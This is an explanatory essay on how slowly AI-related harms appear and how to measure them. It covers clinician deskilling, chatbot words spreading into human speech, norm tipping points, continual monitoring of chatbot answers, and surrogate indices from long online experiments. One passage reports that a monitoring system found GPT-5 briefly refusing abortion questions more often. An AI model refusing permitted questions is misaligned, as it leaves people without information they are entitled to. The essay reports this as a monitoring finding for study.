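*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years. Half of its examination rooms had AI, and the same doctors worked with and without it. Their unaided detection rate did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived got better at it. Three years is long enough for a slow loss to appear, but also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss.

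Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also note that doctors in the Japanese study found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without AI and 0.7% with it. They suggest that the AI may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In his *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answers that the cancers were few, 31 against 16, and averaged about 2 cm across, so the doctors would hardly have needed AI to see them. He thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the researchers had not measured. That is plausible, but such differences would also make the study's other comparisons between the groups less reliable.

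Reviewers disagree about how to interpret this evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study, and lists seasonal variation as one possible explanation for the result. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* compares that study with a trial that found no such effect and calls the evidence inconsistent. Together, the studies suggest that a lasting loss of skill within a few months is unlikely. They don't show whether doctors who use AI on some days pay less attention on the days they work without it.

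### Ten years with an accounting system

Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports on accountants whom Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues described in 2018. The accountants had used an automated system, which did not involve AI, for more than a decade and had not kept practising. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

The skills may have faded in much less than a decade. If the loss had a time constant of one year, 95% of the accountants' eventual loss would have happened within three years, and at least seven of the ten years would be detection lag. If the time constant was five years, 63% of the loss would have happened after five years and 86% after ten, and the accountants would still have been getting worse when the system disappeared. A single test at the end can't distinguish these two cases. The results that Arthur and colleagues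 pooled make the faster decline more plausible, since people lost so much within about a year of complete disuse.

The detection lag is easier to calculate in Poland. The last examinations took place in March 2022, and the journal published the results in August 2025. If the AI did cause the fall, the harm took at most about three months to arise and become measurable, and the results became public 41 months later. The centres routinely recorded what their doctors found, so the analysis could have been done much faster without changing how doctors adapt.

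The pace of medical work limits how quickly such a study can finish. The Norwegian trial lasted from November 2021 to June 2025, partly because each doctor had to do about a hundred examinations in each phase. More doctors could have completed the same total number of examinations sooner, but the researchers wanted to measure the effect of months of AI use, and adding doctors would not have shortened those months.

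Airline pilots are a third case, but the evidence for when their skills fade is thin. Replying to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues cite 2016 research by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that excessive automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. General results on skill decay suggest that pilots would keep their feel for the controls longer than their ability to track the plane's position without a map display. A simulator test of landing by hand might therefore miss the skill that fades first.

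### Testing people without the tool

Employers could detect skill loss sooner by regularly testing people without the tool. If the accountants had closed the books by hand once a year, their employer would have discovered a serious loss within about a year after it became measurable. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately and schedule periods when doctors work without AI, either on patients or in simulations.

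A hospital can usefully test more often if its doctors do more examinations. To detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% reliably, it needs about 820 unaided examinations before the change and as many after it. One doctor doing ten a week would take more than a year and a half to do that many. Ten such doctors together would take about eight weeks, but the hospital could not tell from their average which of them had become worse.

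Testing on patients may also harm some of them. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points, doctors who examine 820 patients without it will find no adenoma in about 66 cases where AI would have helped them find one. If the AI doesn't help experienced doctors, as in the Norwegian trial, examining patients without it does not cause this harm. A hospital has to decide whether to run the test before it knows which result applies to its own staff.

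Testing doctors on recorded examinations would avoid the risk. A hospital could show each doctor 200 video clips in which experts have already marked every growth, and have the results the same day. But a doctor who knows it is a test will probably concentrate. If the Polish doctors lost attention and not skill, they might do well on the clips and still miss adenomas in real patients. A hospital could tell the two problems apart by using both kinds of test. Poor results on the clips would suggest that doctors need practice, while good results on the clips but poor ones with patients would suggest that they need something to keep them alert.

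Regular tests also give people practice, so they may prevent some of the loss they are meant to detect. This is good for patients, but an employer who tests everyone each month will learn little about skill loss among people elsewhere who never work unaided. To find out, researchers would have to leave some people untested for a year or more. An AI company or employer that wants early evidence would therefore choose a different testing schedule from one that wants to protect its staff from skill loss.

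### How fast a lost skill returns

The damage from late detection depends on how quickly people can relearn lost skills. Relearning usually takes less time than learning did. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that he could relearn lists of syllables faster than he had first learned them, even when he could no longer recite them. If the same is true of accounting, someone who can't remember how to calculate depreciation by hand may be able to do it again after an afternoon with an old file.

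Suppose an accountant in a withdrawal test takes three days to prepare her first set of accounts, two days for the second and one day, her normal time before automation, for the third. On average, she seems half as fast as she used to be. The first set shows how much she had lost, and the third shows she could recover it within a week. Researchers should report both, because an accountant may have a week to recover, but a pilot whose automation fails during an approach does not.

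The Norwegian trial offers only indirect evidence about recovery. The doctors may have become less attentive while they used AI and recovered before the researchers measured them, or they may never have become less attentive. To find out which, a trial would have to test the same doctors without AI every few weeks, both while they were using it for other patients and after they had stopped. That trial would show how fast people recover from months of AI use, but it would not predict how accountants recover from a decade without practice.

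### People who never learn the skill

Retraining is meant to recover a skill that people once had, but trainees who start work with AI may never acquire that skill. Researchers found this kind of skill gap after a single session among the software engineers learning Trio. The consequences for a profession could take much longer to appear.

The evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees who wait for the AI's markings will not learn to search the bowel systematically, and they recommend regular sessions without AI. Okumura's reply cites a study by Orzeszko and colleagues. According to its title, trainees who began with AI did better in their later colonoscopies.

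The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found more polyps while they used AI, but were not significantly better afterwards than before. Without AI, they might have improved over the 17 months between the average examination in the first phase and the average one in the last, so their lack of improvement could itself be a harm. But Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees stopped improving after their first 300 colonoscopies, and these doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 before the trial. Only a comparison with similar trainees who never used AI could show whether using it kept these doctors from improving.

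A trainee's missing skills may do little damage while a senior colleague checks the work. Suppose programmers take eight years to reach a senior post and then hold it for 20. If trainees began to rely on AI this year, the first of them would start checking other people's code in 2034. They would fill about 5% of senior posts by 2035 and half by 2044. A company that tracked only its rate of serious software failures could wait most of that time for clear evidence of skill loss.

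A company need not wait until its trainees become senior staff to find out whether they lack the skill. It could ask second-year trainees to repair, without AI, the kind of faulty program that senior staff have to repair, and compare their results with those of people who trained before AI was available. This substitute measure is imperfect because some trainees who fail in their second year may still learn the skill by their eighth, and the company can't discover how many without following them. Employers will also soon have nobody to compare new trainees with unless they recorded how earlier trainees did on the same task or keep training some people without AI.

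Even a real skill deficit may prove harmless. By 2034, AI might find the faults that senior programmers find now, just as few accountants today need to add long columns of figures by hand. Rinta-Kahila expects that future programmers without hands-on experience may not understand the foundations of coding well. Whether that matters depends on what senior programmers will still have to do themselves, and a test given today can measure only the skills that seem important now.

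## Changes in shared norms

Testing a trainee programmer without AI can show that she lacks a skill, but researchers can't identify a norm by testing people one at a time, because what each person considers acceptable depends partly on what she sees others do. If most scientists disclose that a chatbot helped write their papers, one who doesn't is hiding something. She is only following custom if hardly anyone discloses it, and a colleague who does may look less capable.

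### Slow change, then sudden change

Suppose an office of 100 people requires everyone to say when a chatbot wrote part of a report. Ten people ignore the rule. The most easily swayed of the others would ignore it too if they saw 12 people doing so, the next if they saw 13, and so on. For three years nothing changes. Then two people who followed the rule leave, and their replacements ignore it. Now 12 people ignore the rule, so the most easily swayed person joins them, which brings the number to 13. If one more person stops following the rule every day, nobody will follow it within three months.

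The harm in the worked model grew fastest at the start, so a large enough study could find it within days. In this office the harm does not grow until the two replacements arrive, so researchers could not detect any growth before then, even by questioning all 100 people. Studying many separate offices would help, because a few would change early. But some norms are shared by a whole country or profession, which leaves researchers only one group to study.

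In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) produced such a change in an online game. They divided 194 people into ten groups. In each round, players met in random pairs and each typed a name for a face in a picture. They gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, so each group soon settled on one name. The researchers' accomplices then all began to type a different name, and never switched to the group's.

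In five groups, accomplices made up less than 25% of the players, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, accomplices made up 25% to 31%, and most of the other players switched. In one case, the difference between failure and success was one accomplice.

The switch took few encounters. According to Centola and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), trials lasted 45 rounds on average, and each player had about one encounter per round. An online game can fit 45 encounters into a short time, but colleagues who discuss a report once a week would need most of a year, and a scientist who reviews five papers a year would need nine years. If encounters matter more than days, how long a norm takes to change depends on how often people see each other follow it or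 break it.

The experiment had only ten groups, and Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal threshold. In their computer simulations, people chose the name they had met most often in their last 12 encounters, and the threshold was about 24%. It rose to about 40% when people remembered 100 encounters, and fell below 10% when they liked the new option twice as much as the old one. A norm that saves people effort, such as not checking a chatbot's claims, might therefore spread with few committed supporters. But the players had no attachment to the name they gave up, whereas many scientists care about honesty in authorship.

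### Chatbot words in scientific papers

Vocabulary is a shared convention, and dated texts record how it changes. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) counted words in 15.1 million abstracts. They used each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to project its frequency in 2024, then compared the projection with the actual frequency. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The researchers found 454 unusually frequent words in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, during the pandemic. Almost all the 2021 words were about subject matter, such as "respiratory", while almost all the 2024 words were stylistic, which a new research topic would not explain.

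Kobak and colleagues concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. The true share is probably higher, because AI can edit an abstract without adding any of the telltale words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found a way to get closer to it. If a share p of abstracts would contain a word without AI, and a share q does contain it, then the share written with AI is at least

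(q − p) / (1 − p)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against 33% expected without AI. AI had therefore helped with at least 25% of abstracts (0.17/0.67), and the true share was higher unless every abstract written with AI contained the word. By combining many words and searching full papers, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 19% of papers showed signs of AI in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 89% in December 2025.

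Their monthly estimates start to rise in early 2023, within a few months of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. But this interval mainly shows how soon scientists started using the tool. A chatbot may have inserted a word such as "delves", or a scientist may have picked it up and typed it, and Kobak and colleagues can't tell which. The same doubt applies to news writing. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that words typical of AI writing became 15% more common on average between 2020–21 and 2023–24, while comparable words became 4.5% less common.

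### Chatbot words in conversation

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines unscripted conversation, where people cannot paste in a chatbot's words. Its latest version covers 824,634 podcast episodes that a computer program had classified as spontaneous. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers combined the usage of other words whose popularity had followed the same course over the six years before its release. They excluded close synonyms and words that ChatGPT uses unusually often or rarely.

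In months 13 to 18 after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes of science and technology podcasts than this comparison predicted, with a plausible range of 22% to 63%. The main analysis treats the first 18 months as a whole, so it shows that the shift became detectable within that time, but not in which month it began. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a general sample, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall.

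Yakura and colleagues tried to rule out other causes in two ways. They ran the same procedure on 100 of the comparison words, and none departed as far from its prediction as "delve" did. They also tested 28 earlier dates as if ChatGPT had been released on each of them. On average, use of the words ChatGPT favours sped up after the real release date but not after the earlier dates. A gradual change in how people talk would probably not have produced this difference.

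A smaller study shows how much the amount of data matters. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22 million words from science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Words that chatbots favour became moderately more common overall, but their synonyms did not. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the figure from the larger study, but only from about 30 uses to about 50, which could have been due to chance. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the overall change.

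Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 3% had noticed anything about its choice of words. A person can pick up a word in a single session, but the experiment doesn't show whether they still use it a week later.

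Most of this could happen without any norm, if millions of people each copied the chatbot separately. The later decline of "delve" looks more like the effect of a shared expectation. According to *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), the word became less common in research abstracts after March and April 2024, about when researchers identified it as a sign of AI. Its use in podcasts peaked around the middle of that year. In the last six months of data, to April 2026, science and technology speakers used it 15% less than the comparison predicted. People may have begun to avoid it because they expected others to take it for a chatbot's word.

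But the chatbots also changed. When asked to revise abstracts, GPT-3.5 raised the odds of "delve" appearing about 380-fold, GPT-4o raised them 40-fold, and GPT-5 lowered them slightly. *Beyond Via* (2026) also reports that newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate". The decline could therefore reflect a new norm, less exposure to the word, or both. AI may still be influencing how people talk, since newer models may spread words that nobody is counting.

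The rise in words such as "delve" is harmless, but it shows that a chatbot's habits can spread to people's unaided behaviour, and roughly how soon. It is a poor guide to how long other norms take to change, because some changes carry social risks that using a new word does not. For example, someone who stops admitting to AI use may lose a colleague's trust.

### Surveys of what people accept

Surveys that repeatedly ask what people consider acceptable are harder to find than counts of what they do. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a poll from March 2026 in which 46% of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally. This measures use, which can differ from approval. OpenAI said in 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for personal advice more than they had a year earlier, but a person may ask about his marriage and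 be ashamed of it, and others may consider this normal without ever doing it themselves.

Undisclosed AI use is harder still to measure. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a publisher's survey from mid-2025 in which more than 70% of respondents said they used AI to help write, and suspect that such surveys miss some use because people don't admit to it. They also note that authors often don't disclose AI use in their papers. If everyone hides their use, each scientist may think she is one of the few who use it. A useful survey would therefore ask people whether they use AI without saying so, how many of their colleagues they think do the same, and whether they think this is acceptable.

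Suppose 70% of scientists break a norm, but the average scientist guesses that 30% do. The norm may look stronger than it is, and it could collapse once people learn the true figure. Researchers who noticed the gap would have an early warning. But publishing the result might cause the collapse, much as regular tests without AI give people practice and so change the skills they measure.

Survey researchers could also ask people how many of their colleagues would have to stop disclosing AI use before they stopped too. In the office of 100 people, honest answers would have revealed the chain before it started. But people may not know what they would do, so researchers would have to check the answers against what happened in offices where the norm later changed.

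The meaning of the question may also change. In 2023, chatbots usually remembered nothing from one conversation to the next, but many now remember what a user told them months ago. If approval of asking a chatbot for personal advice rises from 20% to 40%, some people may have changed their standards and others may be judging a different product.

### Losing the comparison group

More time usually gives researchers more data about a slow change, but it can also leave them without non-users to compare with AI users. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that only about 11% of biomedical papers showed no sign of AI in December 2025. The people who wrote those papers are also unlikely to be typical. Over all of 2025, an estimated 37% of papers from countries where most people speak English as their first language showed signs of AI, compared with 72% of papers from elsewhere. Comparing the quality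 of papers written with and without AI would therefore partly compare native English speakers with everyone else.

People who never use AI may also change because others use it. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) give the example of a family member who grows more certain of political claims after talking to a chatbot, so that the whole household comes to expect less checking. The paper proposes a framework and reports no new data, but one would expect any norm to change this way.

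If a norm spreads from AI users to non-users, comparing the two groups would be misleading. Suppose 20% of people originally thought it acceptable to pass on a claim without checking it. AI use raises this to 60% among users, and their influence raises it to 50% among non-users. A study comparing the two groups would find a difference of 10 percentage points, although acceptance among users has risen by 40. Once non-users also reach 60%, the study would find no difference, even though the norm has changed most by then.

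Researchers can instead compare people with their own past, as the word counts do. But that requires forecasting how they would have behaved without AI, and the forecast gets less reliable every year. Holzwarth and colleagues extended a trend from 2018–2022 and say this becomes harder to justify as time passes, because people may copy the style of chatbots or deliberately avoid it. If human authors had come to use "these" in 38% of abstracts instead of the predicted 33%, the estimated minimum share written with AI would fall from 25% to 19%. Yakura and colleagues' method has a similar weakness because it assumes ChatGPT has not affected the comparison words.

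An employer could keep a comparison group by introducing an assistant in a randomly chosen half of its offices a year before the rest. This would work for norms inside an office, such as how soon people expect a reply. The comparison would last only a year, and it would work less well for norms that staff bring from home, where they may already use a chatbot.

### Answers nobody recorded

To find out whether a chatbot changed a norm, researchers also need to know what it told people. Metaxa and Engler point out that researchers can't learn afterwards how a model would have answered a question nobody asked at the time. Companies change their models, and the instructions and filters around them, sometimes without announcing it. Some answers also disappear when the user closes the page. Users may keep their own conversations, but the AI company controls that record. Anyone who kept a copy of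 a model with public weights can question it again, though not always with the software that surrounded it.

Yakura and colleagues could measure how often ChatGPT used "delve" because they had queried the early models while they were still available. Researchers in 2030 will be able to study the advice chatbots gave about marriage in 2026 only if someone collects it now.

Metaxa and Engler call for researchers to ask AI models the same questions continually and keep the answers. Their system, AI Watchman, asks about hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion pills, it found that GPT-5 was refusing to answer questions about abortion more often. A week later the refusal rate was back to normal. A yearly audit would almost certainly have missed this. The record does not show why the rate changed.

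Such monitoring requires many queries because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times. With 300 topics and 20 repetitions, that makes 6,000 answers a week for every model, before adding other languages or devices. Chatbots also adapt their answers to a user's past conversations. A monitor with a new account might record cautious advice about a divorce, while a woman who has complained about her husband for two years gets encouragement to go through with one. To cover such cases, researchers would need either conversations donated by volunteers or test accounts with long histories.

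Faster adoption could make a slow harm visible sooner but harder to attribute to AI. Suppose a norm among doctors collapses once a quarter of them have stopped checking an AI's summaries of patient records. If they reach that point in one year instead of five, the harm appears four years earlier. But researchers then have only one year to record how doctors behaved before the collapse, and fewer hospitals without AI for comparison.

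Rapid adoption helped researchers study the increased use of "delve". ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months of its release, so researchers could look for a change after a known date. One model also dominated for about 18 months. People now use many models from several companies, which makes a change harder to trace to any one of them.

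## Long experiments and early measures that stand in for late outcomes

Online companies can study slow changes under better conditions than researchers who track a whole profession's vocabulary, because they decide which version of their service each user gets. They can assign users to versions at random and keep them on the same version for months. Some companies have done this to find out how long users take to adapt, and whether they could have learned this sooner from early results.

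### Separating what people learn from how they react

People who use a search engine gradually learn how much attention its ads deserve. They stop noticing the ads if past ones were usually irrelevant, and click more readily if past ones were useful. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how they measured this learning at Google.

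Suppose Google shows one group of users more ads than another for three months, and the first group clicks on a shrinking share of them. These users may have learned to ignore ads, but the season or a change to Google's ad system could also explain the decline. Such influences can easily be larger than the effect of learning, and Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to adjust for them statistically.

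The experiment ended with a period in which both groups saw the same ads, so any difference in clicking during that period came from what the users had experienced earlier. Like a withdrawal test, this reveals a change in the people themselves, but only after months of treatment.

To follow the learning as it happened, they also showed the extra ads each day to a new random sample of people who otherwise saw the usual number. Both this sample and the long-term group saw the same ads that day, so any difference between them had to come from the long-term group's earlier exposure to the extra ads. The insurance company could do something similar by lending its assistant for a day to employees who normally work without it. If these employees checked nearly every draft while colleagues with three months' experience of the assistant checked one in ten, that experience would explain the difference,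 even if the drafts were unusually hard that day.

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. After each change, people's willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and the same learning rate fitted all ten curves reasonably well. The long-term studies usually lasted about three months.

A shared learning rate helps with a problem in the worked model, where early data reveal only the ratio of the final harm to the time constant. If earlier studies have established the time constant, a short study can estimate the final harm. With a time constant of 90 days, 28% of the final effect has appeared after 30 days, so researchers can multiply the 30-day result by 3.5, though this also multiplies any chance error by 3.5. If the time constant for a new product is actually 360 days, the right multiplier is 12.5, and researchers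 who used 3.5 would predict just over a quarter of the true effect.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) also describes a model that Google used to predict the final effect from short-term measures, without waiting for it to appear. The main finding from the model is that people learn from the quality of the ads they have seen or clicked on. Partly because of this research, Google halved the number of ads in its mobile search over two years. Short tests alone might have favoured more ads, because the extra revenue comes at once and users learn to ignore ads only later.

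The predictions worked for a fairly large class of changes to the ads system, but Hohnhold and colleagues found changes to page design much harder to model. They also had very few data points, since each one required a long study. Google could therefore predict long-term effects without a long study only after it had completed several, and only for changes similar to those it had already studied.

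### A year before the effect levelled off

A three-month experiment would have been too short to measure the full effect of advertising on listening at Pandora, an internet radio service that plays ads between songs. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with almost 35 million listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. Nine groups, each of about 1.8 million people, heard different amounts of advertising, from 2.7 to 5.0 ads an hour on average, and a larger control group heard the usual amount. In the final month, each additional ad per hour reduced listening time by about 2.1%.

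In the early estimates, 1% more advertising reduced listening time by about 0.02%. By the end of the experiment, the reduction was 0.07%. Goli and colleagues conclude that an experiment of a month or two could have underestimated the long-run effect by a factor of three. The weekly differences between the groups grew for 12 to 15 months before mostly leveling off.

Pandora had 1.8 million people in each group, enough to measure the effect after one month very precisely. That effect was only about a third of its later size, so a shortage of participants can't explain the low early estimate.

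However, new listeners kept joining the experiment, so many of those in the later measurements had heard the changed number of ads for much less than a year. The 12 to 15 months are therefore not the time one person takes to adapt. The groups also still heard different numbers of ads at the end, so this comparison, unlike Google's, does not separate learning from immediate annoyance.

The choice of early measure would also have mattered. Only about 18% of the final decline came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. A company that tracked only listening time on days of use would have missed the rest, which came from people using Pandora on fewer days or not at all. Similarly, a companion chatbot might gradually make its users phone a friend less often while hardly changing how long each call lasts.

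A later experiment on Pandora changed the number of ads for more than seven million users over 18 months. According to *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise, but the effect on paid subscription sales stabilised in less than six months. The time needed to observe the effects of a single change can therefore differ by outcome, even within one product.

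### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

A company would rather not wait a year before every decision. The *surrogate index* is a method for combining several early measures into a prediction of a late outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, first circulated as a working paper in 2019, describe how to use it when researchers have two sets of data. One is a new experiment that has recorded only early measures. The other is a set of older records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome, but not who received the treatment. The procedure has four steps:

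1. In the older records, work out how the early measures predict the late outcome.
2. Run the new experiment long enough to record the same early measures.
3. Use the relationship from the older records to predict each participant's late outcome. This prediction is the surrogate index.
4. Compare the average prediction for the treated group with the average for the control group. The difference is the estimated late effect.

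For example, the insurer might want to know how a new version of its assistant will affect errors in week 26. It has six months of records from employees who used earlier versions. In these records, each 10-point drop in the share of drafts that an employee checked in week four went with 0.4 more wrong answers a week in week 26. Each 10 seconds less spent on a check went with another 0.1. The insurer now gives the new version to half of its new staff, chosen at random, and the old version to the rest. By week four, those with the new version check 15 percentage points fewer drafts and spend 20 seconds less on each check. The predicted effect is

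1.5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.8

more wrong answers per employee each week, 22 weeks before anyone could count them.

The prediction is valid under three conditions. First, the two groups must be comparable at the start, which random assignment achieves. Second, the relationship between the early measures and the late outcome must be the same in the experiment as in the older records. Third, the treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early measures. This means that among employees who have the same background, check the same number of drafts and spend the same time checking them, knowing which version they use must not help predict their later errors.

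This last condition would fail if the new version's mistakes were harder to spot, because employees who checked just as carefully would then miss more of them. The insurer could not detect this failure from its two sets of data, because the experiment does not yet include the late errors and the records do not show how employees respond to the new version.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California, for which researchers had followed people in four places for nine years. They set aside the late outcomes from one place, Riverside. Using data from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, they worked out how employment, earnings and welfare payments in the early years predicted later employment, then applied this relationship to Riverside's early results. Six quarters of data were enough to produce estimates close to the real long-run effect.

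A policymaker in Riverside could have had the answer after 18 months instead of nine years, but only because nine years of data were already available from other places. Athey and colleagues propose building a "library" of early measures that have successfully predicted long-term outcomes in several studies. Each entry would shorten the wait for later programmes of the same kind, though the first programme of each kind would still require the full wait.

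The index also reduced the standard error of the estimated effect by 35%, about as much as having 2.4 times as many participants would. That gain in precision is valid only if the three conditions hold, and a small standard error does not show whether they do.

In another test, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares predictions with a business's actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the predicted effect was indistinguishable from the real one. But when the researchers used early revenue alone to choose which customers to target, the result was not detectably better than the existing policy, so the early data were useful only when combined with a model of later outcomes.

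Older records can mislead even if a change affects late outcomes only through the early measures. A conscientious employee may check more drafts in week four and also make fewer mistakes of other kinds in week 26. Estimates based on the records would then exaggerate how many errors result from less checking, because a new assistant that discourages checking does not make anyone less conscientious in other ways. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such hidden common causes can lead to overestimates of the late effect. They can even make a change look beneficial when its late effect is harmful.

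Goli and colleagues found a similar problem at Pandora when they tried to estimate the effect of advertising without random assignment. In the randomized experiment, more advertising led more people to buy the version without ads, but analyses of the ordinary differences in advertising between listeners suggested the opposite. An AI company could draw wrong conclusions from years of chat logs in the same way.

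### Early measures that pointed the wrong way

The best-known failure of a substitute measure comes from medicine. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these heartbeats, so doctors prescribed them, expecting them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared such drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats had already been suppressed by treatment. More patients died on the drugs than on the placebo.

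The irregular heartbeats did predict death, but the drugs also affected survival in other ways, so changes in the heartbeats did not capture the drugs' full effect on survival. Longer or more precise heart recordings would not have revealed the problem, so researchers had to compare deaths.

Early results at online companies have also been the opposite of later ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. For a random group of users, Facebook switched off some of the rules that demote clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube demoted "trashy" videos. Three weeks later, people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months they were watching more than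 a comparison group.

Microsoft deliberately gave some Bing users worse search results. These users put more effort into refining their searches, which a company could mistake for growing interest, but they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

In these cases, people needed time to find out how good a service was. Trust in an AI assistant may change in a similar way, but AI harms are harder to detect because users may not know that an answer is wrong. Bing's users could tell that they had not found what they wanted, so they eventually left. A customer who doesn't know that his insurer gave him a wrong answer has no reason to leave, and the employee who passed it on has no reason to stop using the assistant. Usage might stay high indefinitely, so a company could track it for ten years without seeing the harm.

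The workshop participants also thought that such reversals were rare. They cited a review of 200 tests at Netflix, in which the two-week result would have led to the same decision as the two-month result 95% of the time. The early effect on a measure was often the best available predictor of the late effect on that measure. This is evidence against the strong version of the claim, because it suggests that waiting longer would not alter the decision for many changes.

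This evidence is less reassuring about the harms at issue here. Two months may be too soon for a skill to fade, and Netflix measured what matters to its business. Companies also tend to stop experiments early if the results are very bad, so they have less evidence about how harmful changes develop. Sigerson and colleagues themselves say there is little systematic public evidence about how effects change over time.

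### What it takes to validate a substitute

Researchers must observe a late outcome at least once to learn whether an early measure predicts it. The workshop participants agreed that validating a surrogate index, which combines early measures to predict a late outcome, requires some long experiments. A few may be enough to expose a bad index. But to estimate from experiments alone how much weight to give each early measure, a company needs at least as many long experiments as early measures, and usually more.

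An AI company could run long experiments in parallel. For example, it could randomly assign users to ten versions of an assistant, follow all of them for six months, and obtain ten comparisons of early and late effects in the time one experiment takes. Parallel experiments could therefore build a collection of substitute measures quickly, though they can't shorten the first six months.

Analysing many experiments together has its own problem, because chance differences between groups can make an early measure seem to predict late effects. Suppose that no version of the assistant has any effect in any of 50 experiments. In some of them, one group will by chance contain more conscientious people, who check more drafts early on and make fewer errors later. Across the 50 experiments, early checking would then seem to predict the effect of an assistant on late errors. One remedy that Sigerson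 and colleagues describe is to split the participants in each experiment at random into two halves, and compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other. Chance differences in one half do not carry over to the other, but the assistant's real effects appear in both.

A validated measure can also become unreliable. The workshop participants generally found that an index works well only for experiments like those it was based on. An index based on changes to notifications could be very misleading about changes to the order of posts. It also becomes outdated as notifications change, or if people start trying to improve the measure for its own sake. For example, if records show that people who return after seven days tend to stay for months, a company might send everyone a reminder on day seven. More people would return that day, but they would not necessarily stay for months.

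AI products change especially fast. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* cites an Oxford study that found chatbots often gave wrong health advice. By the time Axios discussed the study, OpenAI had replaced the version of ChatGPT it tested with GPT-5.2. But most of the wrong advice was due to how people asked their questions. A finding about how people use a model can still apply after the model is replaced, if people keep asking the same way and the new model doesn't compensate.

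An early measure saves waiting only while it still predicts the late outcome. Suppose a company needs 12 months to validate a measure. If the measure remains predictive for 18 months from the start of the study, the company can use it for six months. If it remains predictive for only 12, it stops being useful just as validation ends. Faster AI development could shorten the time a measure stays valid without shortening the study needed to validate it. The company could start a new long study every three months to check whether the measure still works, but each result would describe people who began a year earlier.

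Some companies already keep groups of users for very long comparisons. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes a nine-year experiment on Facebook that used a group of users the company had left out of its tests. Facebook kept this group to measure the combined effect of many changes. A company that left some users on an old AI model could likewise measure only the combined effect of all later changes.

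### Early signs of harm from AI

Several signs of adaptation to AI appear early enough to be useful.

| Early sign | Late harm it might predict | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Checking fewer answers, or checking them faster | More uncorrected errors | The user may have learned which answers need checking |
| Asking for answers instead of explanations | A skill that fades or never develops | The user may already know the subject, or may have been struggling from the start |
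| Giving up sooner when working without AI | Less ability to work alone | The reluctance may pass by the next day |

Nobody appears to have shown that when an AI system changes one of these signs, the change predicts harm months later. The ten-minute experiments with fractions, for example, measured whether people gave up but did not follow them long enough to link giving up to a later loss.

Researchers have to validate an early measure before using it to predict a late outcome, because early effects can develop in different ways. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, some effects grew and others shrank, so multiplying each measure's first result by the same factor would have given a badly wrong prediction for at least one measure. Week four is also early for a harm that takes a year to appear.

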